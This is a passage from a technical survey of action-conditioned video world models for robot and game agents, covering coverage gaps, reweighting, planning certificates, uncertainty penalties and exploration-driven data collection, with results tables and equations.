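Such false successes are harmful if engineers use the model to train a robot. Chen and colleagues tried a published method that alternates between updating the world model and training a policy on experience the model generates. With Ctrl-World, one of the six models, the policy's success rate on a task that involves turning a QR code fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. They attribute the decline to generated experience that showed false progress or didn't match the commands, although they didn't isolate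 the cause.

### Broader actions and two extra training signals

Chen and colleagues next fine-tuned each model on a broader mix of data, which kept the expert demonstrations and added other kinds of actions. The gated error over all 1,750 sequences fell in every case:

| Model | Expert data | Broader data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.038 | 0.029 | 23% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 19% |
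| Cosmos3 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 19% |
| DreamDojo | 0.031 | 0.024 | 24% |
| Motus | 0.071 | 0.037 | 48% |
| LingBotVA | 0.057 | 0.045 | 22% |

The added data consisted of local perturbations, cross-state replays, policy rollouts and samples of feasible actions, the same four kinds used in the test. The improvement therefore shows that the models can learn these actions from examples, but not that broad data helps with kinds of actions still missing from the training data. Testing that would require leaving one kind out of training and checking whether the error on it falls anyway.

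In a smaller experiment, the researchers added the four kinds of data one at a time. Feasible-space samples, the most varied kind, lowered the trajectory error from 0.031 to 0.028. Policy rollouts, added last, lowered it from 0.024 to 0.020. Each addition also made the training data more like another part of the test, so the gains are weak evidence of which kind is most useful in general.

The researchers' own model, WorldSync, starts from a publicly available video generator and combines the broader data with two extra training signals. One signal makes the video model keep track of the robot. It comes from a small added network that reads the video model's internal features and predicts how far each gripper will have moved, turned and opened at each of 32 future steps. This network doesn't receive the actions, so it can succeed only if the features contain the actions' effects. The researchers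 discard it after training.

The other signal compares two futures. Suppose the simulator runs action sequences A and B from the same state, and let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the compressed codes of the resulting videos. The model generates video by starting from noise $\epsilon$ and learning the direction from the clean code to the noise, which is $\epsilon-x^A$ for the first video and $\epsilon-x^B$ for the second. If both start from the same noise, it cancels when we subtract one direction from the other:

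$$(\epsilon-x^A)-(\epsilon-x^B)=x^B-x^A$$

Training therefore pushes the difference between the model's two predictions, $\Delta_\theta$, toward the true difference by minimizing $\lVert\Delta_\theta-(x^B-x^A)\rVert^2$. A model that ignores its action input makes the same prediction both times, so $\Delta_\theta$ is zero and the loss is the full squared difference between the videos. In ordinary training, as with the corridor walker, the penalty for ignoring actions can be very small. When the two action sequences have the same result, the true difference is zero, so predicting no difference is correct. The method needs pairs of recordings that start from the same state, which usually requires a simulator.

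On ten of the tasks, the data and the two signals each helped:

| Training | Gated error | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert data | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Broader data | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Broader data, gripper prediction | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Broader data, paired futures | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Broader data, both signals | 0.019 | 0.014 |

On the full test, WorldSync's gated error was 0.0234, nearly the same as DreamDojo's 0.0237 with the broader data. Cosmos-Predict2.5 followed the trajectories more closely than WorldSync, with an error of 0.013 versus 0.018, but more of its videos failed the visual checks.

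How the actions enter the network matters too. Chen and colleagues compared nine existing methods for feeding in actions, using the same video generator and the same broad training data. The trajectory error ranged from 0.014 for the best method, which lets the action adjust the signals inside every block of the network, to 0.034 for the worst. Because the training data was the same, poor coverage can't explain the difference.

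To see whether better action-following helps a robot, they repeated the policy training with two filters, which removed imagined rollouts that showed too little progress on the task or whose motion didn't fit the commands. Of 3,000 rollouts in the first round of a simulated bin-emptying task, 553 from WorldSync and 452 from expert-trained Ctrl-World passed. After two rounds, success had risen from 52% to 65% with WorldSync and to 57% with Ctrl-World.

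On four real-robot tasks, policies trained with WorldSync ended 12 to 24 percentage points ahead of those trained with Ctrl-World. On the box-packing task, success rose from 40% to 60% with WorldSync and did not change with Ctrl-World. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so one trial changes it by four points. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and training signals, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

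### Letting the robot play

Yin and colleagues looked for a source of broader data that doesn't need a simulator or a person at the controls. In their system, PlayWorld, a real robot arm plays with objects on a table:

1. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, receives the camera picture and produces a short instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl.
2. A general-purpose robot policy tries to carry out the instruction.
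3. If an object has drifted out of the work area, the next instruction is to bring it back.

The vision-language model varies the verbs and object names in the instructions. The robot policy handles common instructions well, but small changes in wording often make it behave differently, and the researchers use this weakness to get varied behavior. Limits on each joint prevent violent movements. The system can run unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight.

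They compared six hours of this robot play with six hours of human demonstrations and six hours of human play, in which a person operated the robot freely. Every model started from the same pretrained version of Ctrl-World. The test used 533 clips of various robot policies at work, which people had sorted by what happened in them. Each model received the first moments of a clip and the robot's actions, and had to predict the rest. The table shows LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features, where lower is better:

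| What happened | Human demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object deforms | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

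The three six-hour data sources gave nearly equal error on successful attempts. Robot play reduced the error compared with demonstrations by about 18% on missed grasps and 14% on collisions. The models trained on human data often generated a success where the real robot had failed.

The robot play data may have had some advantage in this test, because 122 of the clips came from the same family of policies that generated it. But most of the clips came from other policies, and the pattern of results fits the gaps in the demonstrations.

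Increasing robot play from 6 to 30 hours improved most scores, while adding human demonstrations brought only marginal gains. The improvements from extra play were not concentrated in rare events. LPIPS scores improved most for successes, while both LPIPS and SSIM got slightly worse for collisions. Yin and colleagues note that much of the play is repetitive. Training first on common motions and gradually shifting toward rare ones reduced the collision error to 0.072 but barely changed the other scores.

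Predictions for fruit and blocks that were absent from training also improved as the researchers added more kinds of other objects to the training data. The first third of the added objects provided about 70% of the total improvement for fruit and almost 80% for blocks.

The same models were then tested on predicting how well 18 policies would perform. Each policy made 20 attempts in the real world and 50 in each world model. Success rates in the robot-play model correlated with the real ones at 0.88. The human-play model did worst, and its videos were often blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety can hurt when it doesn't match what policies do. Human play was still second only to robot play for predicting missed grasps, so the same data can help predict single events and still give poor predictions over a whole attempt.

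Finally, they used reinforcement learning inside the model to improve policies for taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. These policies had learned from only five to ten demonstrations. They report that real-world success improved by up to 65%. In the paper's introduction, the baseline for this figure is the policy before fine-tuning, but in the results section it is the policy fine-tuned in the model trained on demonstrations.

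In that demonstration-trained model, policies learned to exploit cases where the model wrongly predicted success, and their real-world performance became unstable. Training a policy for a long time in the robot-play model could also make it worse, because small errors in depth or contact can change whether an attempt succeeds. The researchers suggest stopping training early, using tests on the real robot to decide when.

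### What pretraining supplies

Unlabeled video teaches a model what things look like. In a preliminary experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 without any videos of the Nether, and it predicted scenes there poorly. When the videos were included, the model could predict most of the effects of ordinary play there, even though its action labels came only from the Overworld.

In the one direct comparison, pretraining on more robot video didn't help the model follow unusual commands more accurately. Chen and colleagues trained a second version of WorldSync, pretrained on 1,011 hours of robot recordings. The share of its videos that passed the visual checks rose from 97.9% to 98.2%, but its trajectory error didn't improve, going from 0.0176 to 0.0180. Both versions then learned from the broad action data, which may have taught them whatever the robot recordings could have.

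Among the six models in the WorldEcho test, more pretraining was not associated with smaller errors either. Cosmos3 was pretrained on 61,300 hours of video with actions, mostly first-person human video, and had the largest error. DreamDojo was pretrained on 44,711 hours of first-person human video and had the smallest error. Chen and colleagues warn that the models differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled comparison.

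Fine-tuning may also have overwritten some of what the pretrained models had learned about unusual actions. Each model went through 40,000 updates on expert recordings, in which the usual result nearly always followed. If so, part of the problem comes from the narrow fine-tuning data rather than from what the models failed to learn in pretraining. The test covered the models only after fine-tuning, so its results can't separate these two causes.

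In both cases, broad pretraining did not prevent errors after fine-tuning on narrow data. Ctrl-World had learned from about 95,000 robot recordings in 564 scenes, and after fine-tuning on demonstrations it still generated videos of successes that didn't happen. A large video collection probably includes many cups slipping out of hands, but it doesn't record which commands would make a particular robot drop a particular cup. A model can learn that only from recordings that include the commands, or by generalizing from similar recordings.

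## Can better training replace missing data, and how should new data be collected?

A team with a narrow dataset can change how it trains on its existing clips, let the planner search longer, steer the planner away from unfamiliar actions, or record a few well-chosen new clips. Kim and colleagues, whose blurred video example appeared earlier, compared these options at three levels of coverage.

### One decision, three levels of coverage

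In each test, the planner is given a scene. It uses the world model to generate a video for each candidate action, scores the videos and picks one action for the whole clip. In the training data, the behavior policy has a default action for the common case and takes a different action in a fixed share of clips (25%, 5% or 0.5%). The test scenes often need one of those other actions.

Most of the detailed results come from a simulated version of Language-Table, in which a robot pushes a named block toward a target. The other settings are real videos of the same task, a ball kicked toward a goal line while a gust pushes it sideways, and a simulated arm that either pushes a block or reaches for a point. The main world model has only 28 million parameters so that the researchers could repeat each result over 20 random seeds. They rescale regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a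 random action scores 1 on average.

### A certificate for trusting a plan

Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the true expected score of action $a$ in scene $x$, and let $\hat u(x,a)$ be the model's prediction of it. The regret of a planner $\pi$ is the difference between the true expected score of the best planner $\pi^*$ and that of $\pi$. If we write each true score as the predicted score plus the model's error, the regret becomes the difference in predicted scores plus the difference in errors.

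The recordings show the model's errors only on recorded actions, so the second part has to be reweighted by how much more often a planner takes an action than the behavior policy $\pi_b$ does:

$$\alpha_\pi(x,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}$$

A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

$$\text{regret}(\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon\,\lVert\alpha_{\pi^*}-\alpha_\pi\rVert+\mathbb E\big[\hat u(x,a^*)-\hat u_\pi(x)\big],$$

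where $a^*$ is the truly best action and $\hat u_\pi(x)$ is the average predicted score of the planner's own choices. The model error $\epsilon$ is a root-mean-square average over the training data. It leaves out any error shared by all actions in a scene, because that doesn't affect which action looks best. The double bars are a root-mean-square average too, and measure the support mismatch.

Suppose the planner has two actions and always takes the default, but the other action is better. If the other action makes up a share $q$ of the recordings, the mismatch is $\sqrt{1/q+1/(1-q)}$. The mismatch is 2.3 when $q$ is 25%, 4.6 at 5% and 14.2 at 0.5%. With a tenth as many recordings of the rare action, the model has to be about three times as accurate for the same guarantee.

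Nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance, so Kim and colleagues compare the planner with each fixed action $b$ instead. Their certificate is the predicted advantage over always taking $b$, minus an allowance for model error and poor support:

$$\text{Cert}_b=\mathbb E\big[\hat u_\pi(x)-\hat u(x,b)\big]-\hat\epsilon\,\lVert\hat\alpha_b-\hat\alpha_\pi\rVert$$

If the predicted advantage is 0.3 and the estimated error $\hat\epsilon$ is 0.05, a mismatch of 4.6 leaves a margin of 0.07. A mismatch of 14.2 leaves a margin of −0.41, so we can't confirm from the data that the planner is better. The model passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every $b$.

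Passing does not guarantee optimality, since the best action can differ from scene to scene. The researchers therefore also compute a certificate for each scene, but it compares the chosen action only with actions that have enough data. The estimate of $\hat\epsilon$ is also a weak point because it comes from validation clips. If these follow the same behavior policy, they contain few examples of the actions in doubt.

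The certificate still worked well in practice. In the Language-Table simulation, the 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the 22% of decisions whose videos had the highest PSNR instead gave a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The certificate's rank correlation with regret was −0.67. Some of that reflects differences between models trained with different coverage, but within a single model the correlation was still −0.40, compared with about −0.03 for PSNR. The pattern also held for CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video generator, where certified decisions had a regret of 0.016 and the others 0.245.

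### Giving rare clips more weight

The cheapest remedy is to make rare clips count for more in training. If a target policy $\nu$ tries all actions equally often, each clip should have the weight $\nu(a\mid x)/\pi_b(a\mid x)$. Dividing by an estimate of $\pi_b$ is unstable when the estimate is close to zero, so Kim and colleagues use a method from an earlier paper by the same four researchers. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, train a network to output the weight $\alpha$ directly by minimizing

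$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\alpha(x,a)^2-2\sum_{a'}\nu(a'\mid x)\,\alpha(x,a')\Big].$$

For a single action, the expected loss is $\pi_b\alpha^2-2\nu\alpha$, which is lowest at $\alpha=\nu/\pi_b$. The network therefore learns the right ratio without ever dividing.

The method combines the weights with a second model that predicts what the training loss would be for each action. The weights only correct the difference between that prediction and the real loss. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small if either model is accurate.

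The theory requires *overlap*, meaning roughly that the ratio $\nu/\pi_b$ must not be too large on average. If the behavior policy never takes an action that $\nu$ takes, the ratio is infinite and reweighting cannot help. Very rare actions cause nearly as much trouble. For example, suppose 1,000 clips each show one of two actions and are weighted so that each action counts for half. If 5% of the clips show the rare action, each of those 50 clips has a weight of 10, and the weighted dataset is about as informative as 190 equally weighted clips. If 0.5% show it, each of those five clips has a weight of 100, and the dataset is about as informative as 20 equally weighted clips. Capping the weights keeps training stable but brings back some of the original bias.

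The Language-Table results match this arithmetic. At 5%, reweighting lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and further training focused on the planner's own choices lowered it to 0.14. At 0.5%, regret stayed at 0.72 to 0.73 with every training method. At 25%, there was almost no regret left to reduce.

Results were mixed in other settings. Reweighting lowered regret by 0.23 with the kicked ball at 0.5%, and by 0.13 on the real Language-Table videos. Perhaps a ball's flight is regular enough to learn from a handful of clips. The real-video result needs more caution because nobody could carry out the untaken actions, so a separate model scored their outcomes. When the simulated arm pushed a block, reweighting made decisions worse at both 5% and 25%, because the weights increased noise more than they reduced bias. A check on validation data caught this, so the system kept the ordinary model.

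### Searching longer

The planner can also use more computation on each decision, either by considering more actions or by generating several videos per action and averaging their scores. Averaging 16 videos cuts the random noise in a score to a quarter, but it doesn't correct a mistake that appears in all 16.

At 5%, considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 lowered regret from 0.39 to 0.18 for the reweighted model, which had also been trained further, and from 0.45 to 0.30 for the ordinary model. At 0.5%, the same change raised the ordinary model's regret slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging over 16 videos per action instead of using one showed a similar pattern, lowering the reweighted model's regret from 0.17 to 0.12 at 5% but leaving it above 0.68 at 0.5%.

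This fits the earlier finding by Tian and colleagues that longer searches can replace good plans with bad ones. A longer search helps only if the model is accurate on the actions the search compares.

### Recording what is missing

When support is close to zero, someone has to carry out the missing actions. Kim and colleagues point out that training a model on its own generated videos is no substitute, because these add no evidence. Their collection rule counts how many clips each action lacks. With $n$ clips, $|\mathcal B|$ possible actions and a cap of $M$ on the weights, the shortfall of action $b$ in scene $x$ is

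$$\max\Big(0,\;\frac{n}{|\mathcal B|\,M}-n\,\hat\pi_b(b\mid x)\Big).$$

The fraction is the number of clips the action should have, and the term after it is the number it has. With 10,000 clips, ten actions and a cap of 10, each action should have at least 100 clips, or 1% of the data. An action with 20 clips (0.2%) is 80 short, and an untried action is 100 short. The rule allocates new clips in proportion to these shortfalls.

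Starting from 0.5% coverage in the Language-Table simulation, 300 new clips lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The researchers gave other rules the same budget:

| How the 300 clips were chosen | Regret |
|---|---|
| Where support was missing | 0.29 |
| All actions equally often | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| Where the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| More of the same behavior | 0.38 |
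| The planner's own choices | 0.41 |

Recording the planner's own choices as new data worked badly because this planner stays close to the behavior already in the dataset. Ross and Bagnell's iterative method also records what the planner does, but it adds exploration data in every round and retrains many times, so there are more chances to discover mistakes.

Trying all actions equally often did almost as well as the targeted rule, because nearly every action needs data at 0.5%. Targeting matters more when only some parts of the dataset have gaps. With a budget spread over all three levels of coverage, the researchers' method reached a regret of 0.13 with 600 clips, while an even split needed 900 to reach the same regret.

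Their full system is called CURE, for "Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore". It uses the certificate to decide which remedy to apply. The table shows average regret over four settings, leaving out the arm that only reaches for a point, where there was nothing to fix:

| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More videos per action only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
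| New clips only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Cautious scoring, one model | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Cautious scoring, ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Reweighting everywhere barely helped on average at 5% and made results worse at 25%. CURE gained more by reweighting only where the certificate and the validation check favored it. At 0.5%, new clips accounted for most of the improvement, and no change to training or search helped nearly as much.

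All these results concern one choice followed by one video. They don't show whether the certificate would work for a plan with many steps, where an early mistake can lead the agent into scenes the certificate has never been applied to.

### Staying close to what the model knows

The cautious scoring in the table belongs to an older approach that accepts the gaps and tries to keep the planner out of them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed an influential version for *offline* learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more. The agent trains inside a world model, but receives a reduced reward wherever the model is unsure:

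$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error. With rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, a wrong next state can change later rewards by only a limited amount, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty at least as large as that change. If $u$ is never smaller than the L1 distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions, $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is enough. A policy's total penalized reward in the model is then a lower bound on its total reward in reality, so the agent can safely look for the policy with the highest lower bound.

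With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 9. An action with a reward of 1 and an estimated error of 0.05 then counts as 0.55, so the agent prefers a well-documented action with a reward of 0.6 if both lead to equally good futures. In practice, $u$ comes from the model's own predicted variance, which can be too small. When it is, the guarantee no longer applies. The method still did better than earlier offline methods on a standard benchmark and on two tasks that required going beyond the recorded behavior.

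MOReL, a method published at about the same time as MOPO, is stricter. It ends a rollout as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold, whereas MOPO's penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOReL as building a pessimistic version of the environment that discourages leaving known regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

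Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, judge familiarity with a separate network. They train an autoencoder, which compresses and restores its input, on the same images as the world model. It restores familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. During planning, every predicted state passes through this network, and its restoration error $\ell_i$ is added to the cost of the plan:

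$$\text{cost}=\text{distance from the goal}+w\sum_i \ell_i$$

They tested this on simulated piles of particles, a rope and a cloth, using small datasets of random actions. The cloth dataset had just 100 recordings of five frames each. The table shows how far the final arrangement was from the goal for different weights $w$, where lower is better:

| Task | No penalty | $w=0.125$ | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.375$ | $w=0.5$ |
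|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Rope | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Cloth | 9.23 | 7.40 | 5.37 | 8.25 | 6.11 |

Some caution usually helped, but adding more often reduced the benefit. Jing and Boularias suggest that a large penalty outweighs the goal. The best penalty weight is uncertain, though, because each result averages only five scenes and the cloth results fluctuate. The paper's main comparison also uses the best weight for each task, apparently chosen on those same scenes.

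This kind of check can miss a bad plan whose predicted final state looks familiar, a problem Tian and colleagues also encountered. The corridor model that predicts a step right for every action always predicts a familiar cell, so its restoration error would stay low even when its forecasts were wrong.

Caution also has a drawback when it works as intended. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states, which may include the best route to the goal. In Kim and colleagues' tests, cautious scoring with one model did slightly worse than the ordinary model at 25% coverage (0.15 against 0.13). The ordinary planner already favored recorded actions, so extra caution could prevent few further mistakes.

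An agent that can still act in its environment doesn't have to accept this trade-off. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper, Liu, Peng and colleagues use one measure of uncertainty in two opposite ways. They train five small networks alongside Dreamer 3 to predict the next observation's code, and use the disagreement among the predictions to estimate the model's uncertainty. Disagreement earns a bonus when the agent chooses what to do, but counts against imagined rollouts when the agent learns from them.

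Disagreement normally grows along a rollout, so the filter flags a step only if disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the usual level for that step. It discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged. A single threshold for all steps did worse because it penalized long forecasts just for being long.

On a simulated highway, the agent drove an average of 502 meters after 100,000 training steps, compared with 391 for Dreamer 3. Measured crash intensity rose roughly in proportion to the distance. The bonus and the filter each helped alone, and the combination worked best. On six control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. Liu and colleagues chose control tasks and Atari games on which Dreamer 3 had trouble, so the gains on an average task may be smaller.

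### Rewarding an agent for finding gaps

The bonus comes from an earlier method, Plan2Explore, which explores with no task at all. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, start with a few random episodes and then repeat a loop:

1. Train the world model and five small prediction networks on all the data so far.
2. Train an exploration policy inside the world model, with the networks' disagreement as its only reward.
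3. Run that policy in the real environment and add the recordings to the data.

If $\mu_k(s,a)$ is network $k$'s prediction and $\bar\mu$ is the average of all $K$ predictions, the disagreement is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu\rVert^2.$$

The networks start from different random values, so they tend to give different answers where they have no data and similar ones where they have plenty. Rewarding the agent for this disagreement is better than rewarding it for prediction error, because error never disappears when the outcome is random. If an action flips a coin that shows 0 or 1, even the best prediction is off by about 0.5. But all five networks eventually learn to predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero and the agent moves on to other actions.

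Planning also helps an agent find new data, because an agent that measures novelty only after reaching a place is rewarded for places that are no longer new. Plan2Explore looks for sequences of actions that should later lead to disagreement among its models' predictions, and it did better than a version that looked only one step beyond its data.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images. After exploring without rewards, the agent received a description of the task's reward and learned the task entirely inside its world model. It nearly matched Dreamer, which had access to the rewards throughout training. The clearest evidence about coverage comes from a simulated cheetah, where a world model trained on data from learning to run forward was no more useful for running backward or doing flips than one trained on random exploration. The Plan2Explore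 model worked for all four running and flipping tasks.

*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* applies the idea to a larger model of retro video games. The model predicts each frame as a grid of tokens, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The exploring agent's reward is the entropy of those choices, averaged over the quarter of the grid where the model is least certain. The method requires no extra networks and no reward from the game.

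Entropy is a cruder signal than disagreement, because it is also high when an outcome is random and no amount of data would help. The researchers found that it was highest wherever something moved. That happens to be useful in a side-scrolling game, because running forward and getting past obstacles brings new scenery into view and also earns the agent more reward.

They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 sessions per game, collected by either a random agent or the exploring agent, and tested it on recordings of an agent trained to play well. The last two columns show how many decibels PSNR drops when the model receives a random action instead of the true one, so a higher number means that the model responds more to its controls:

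| Game | PSNR, random data | PSNR, exploration data | Response, random data | Response, exploration data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.0 | 30.6 | 1.19 | 1.47 |
| Super Mario Bros | 34.5 | 36.1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Smurfs | 21.8 | 27.5 | 0.65 | 1.55 |

Exploration data gave better results than random data in every case, though only barely for the controls in Super Mario Bros. The researchers first adapted the part of the model that draws frames to the exploration data. If they didn't do the same for the model trained on random data, some of the gain in PSNR comes from better drawing rather than better prediction.

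*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent based on the world model's actual mistakes rather than its uncertainty. The world model is a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator for Minecraft, first trained on recordings of people looking for caves. The agent starts as a copy of a pretrained Minecraft player. After it plays an episode, the world model predicts the result from the same actions, and the agent's reward increases with the difference between the prediction and what happened. A store of 256 episodes keeps the most useful failures, and an episode loses priority once the model has learned to predict it. Every 24 episodes, the model trains on an equal mix of these failures and the original recordings.

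An agent rewarded for errors will look for the easiest way to cause them. PROWL therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the pretrained player $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[\text{model error}\big]-c\cdot\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how different two policies' action probabilities are. With $c=0.5$, the agent learned to swing the camera wildly, about twice as fast as the other versions. This produced large errors but taught the model little of use. With $c=1$ or more, the agent found failures closer to normal play.

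On three building tasks absent from the first stage of training, the error in predicted motion was 28.2 before any extra training. It was 25.6 after extra training on ordinary play from the unchanged pretrained player, and 24.6 after the same amount of extra training with PROWL. So most of the improvement came from training on more play, and the search for failures reduced the error by a further 4% or so. Compared with ordinary play, the search reduced the error by 7% on the hardest tenth of the clips, and by about 9% on 27 combinations of actions, such as turning while sprinting sideways, that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the ordinary play.

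Rollouts of 10.8 seconds also improved, although the training episodes covered much shorter forecasts. Training on ordinary play barely changed the visual error in these rollouts (0.743 before, 0.745 after), while PROWL lowered it to 0.695. These results come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences could be noise. The building tasks and the long rollouts also used different settings of the method.

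### Uncertain or simply unrecorded?

In Kim and colleagues' test, collecting data where the model was uncertain gave a regret of 0.38, no better than recording more of the same behavior. Collecting it where coverage was missing gave a lower regret of 0.29. Using uncertainty to guide collection did clearly help Plan2Explore and the retro-game agent, and curiosity-driven data came close to expert data in Hansen and Wang's planning tests. These results are compatible because the methods faced different problems.

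Uncertainty doesn't show where new data is needed when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose five networks are trained on the corridor walker who always steps right, and all five learn to ignore the action. They all predict that a step left from cell 50 leads to cell 51. Because they agree, an agent that looks for disagreement has no reason to try the step. Counting the actions recorded at cell 50 would show that nobody has ever stepped left there. Narrow data makes this failure more likely because every network learns the same shortcut from it.

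Counting works well in Kim and colleagues' tests because the actions form a known set, the scenes fall into recognizable groups, and the experimenter can try any action in any scene. When an agent sees the world through a camera, almost every frame is new, so nearly every count is zero and the agent can't use counts to decide where to go first. It can instead plan toward situations where disagreement is high.

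Using disagreement to guide data collection can also save effort where a model generalizes well. If the five networks have correctly learned from other cells what a left step does, their predictions for cell 50 will match, and the agent can collect data elsewhere. A rule based on counts would keep sending the agent to record left steps in cell 50 that the model doesn't need.

The number of rounds of collection and retraining probably matters too. In their comparison, Kim and colleagues collected all 300 clips before retraining, so a misleading signal could waste the whole set. Plan2Explore retrains its networks throughout exploration, so an unexpected result in one place can make them disagree about nearby places where they previously agreed.

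PROWL's signal compares each prediction with what really happened, so it detects errors even when the model is confident. But the agent has to act before the error can be measured, which is less practical on a robot than in Minecraft. The signal also can't distinguish errors caused by gaps in what the model has learned from errors caused by randomness, which is one reason the method needs its penalty and its record of what the model has already learned.

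Counting is therefore the safer choice for a short list of actions that someone can try on demand, especially when the existing data is very narrow. Disagreement is more practical in a large environment that an agent has to navigate, if the first recordings contain enough different actions to keep all the networks from learning the same mistake. The evidence for using disagreement is weaker, because neither Sekar and colleagues nor Güzel and colleagues compared their method with a rule that targets missing support.
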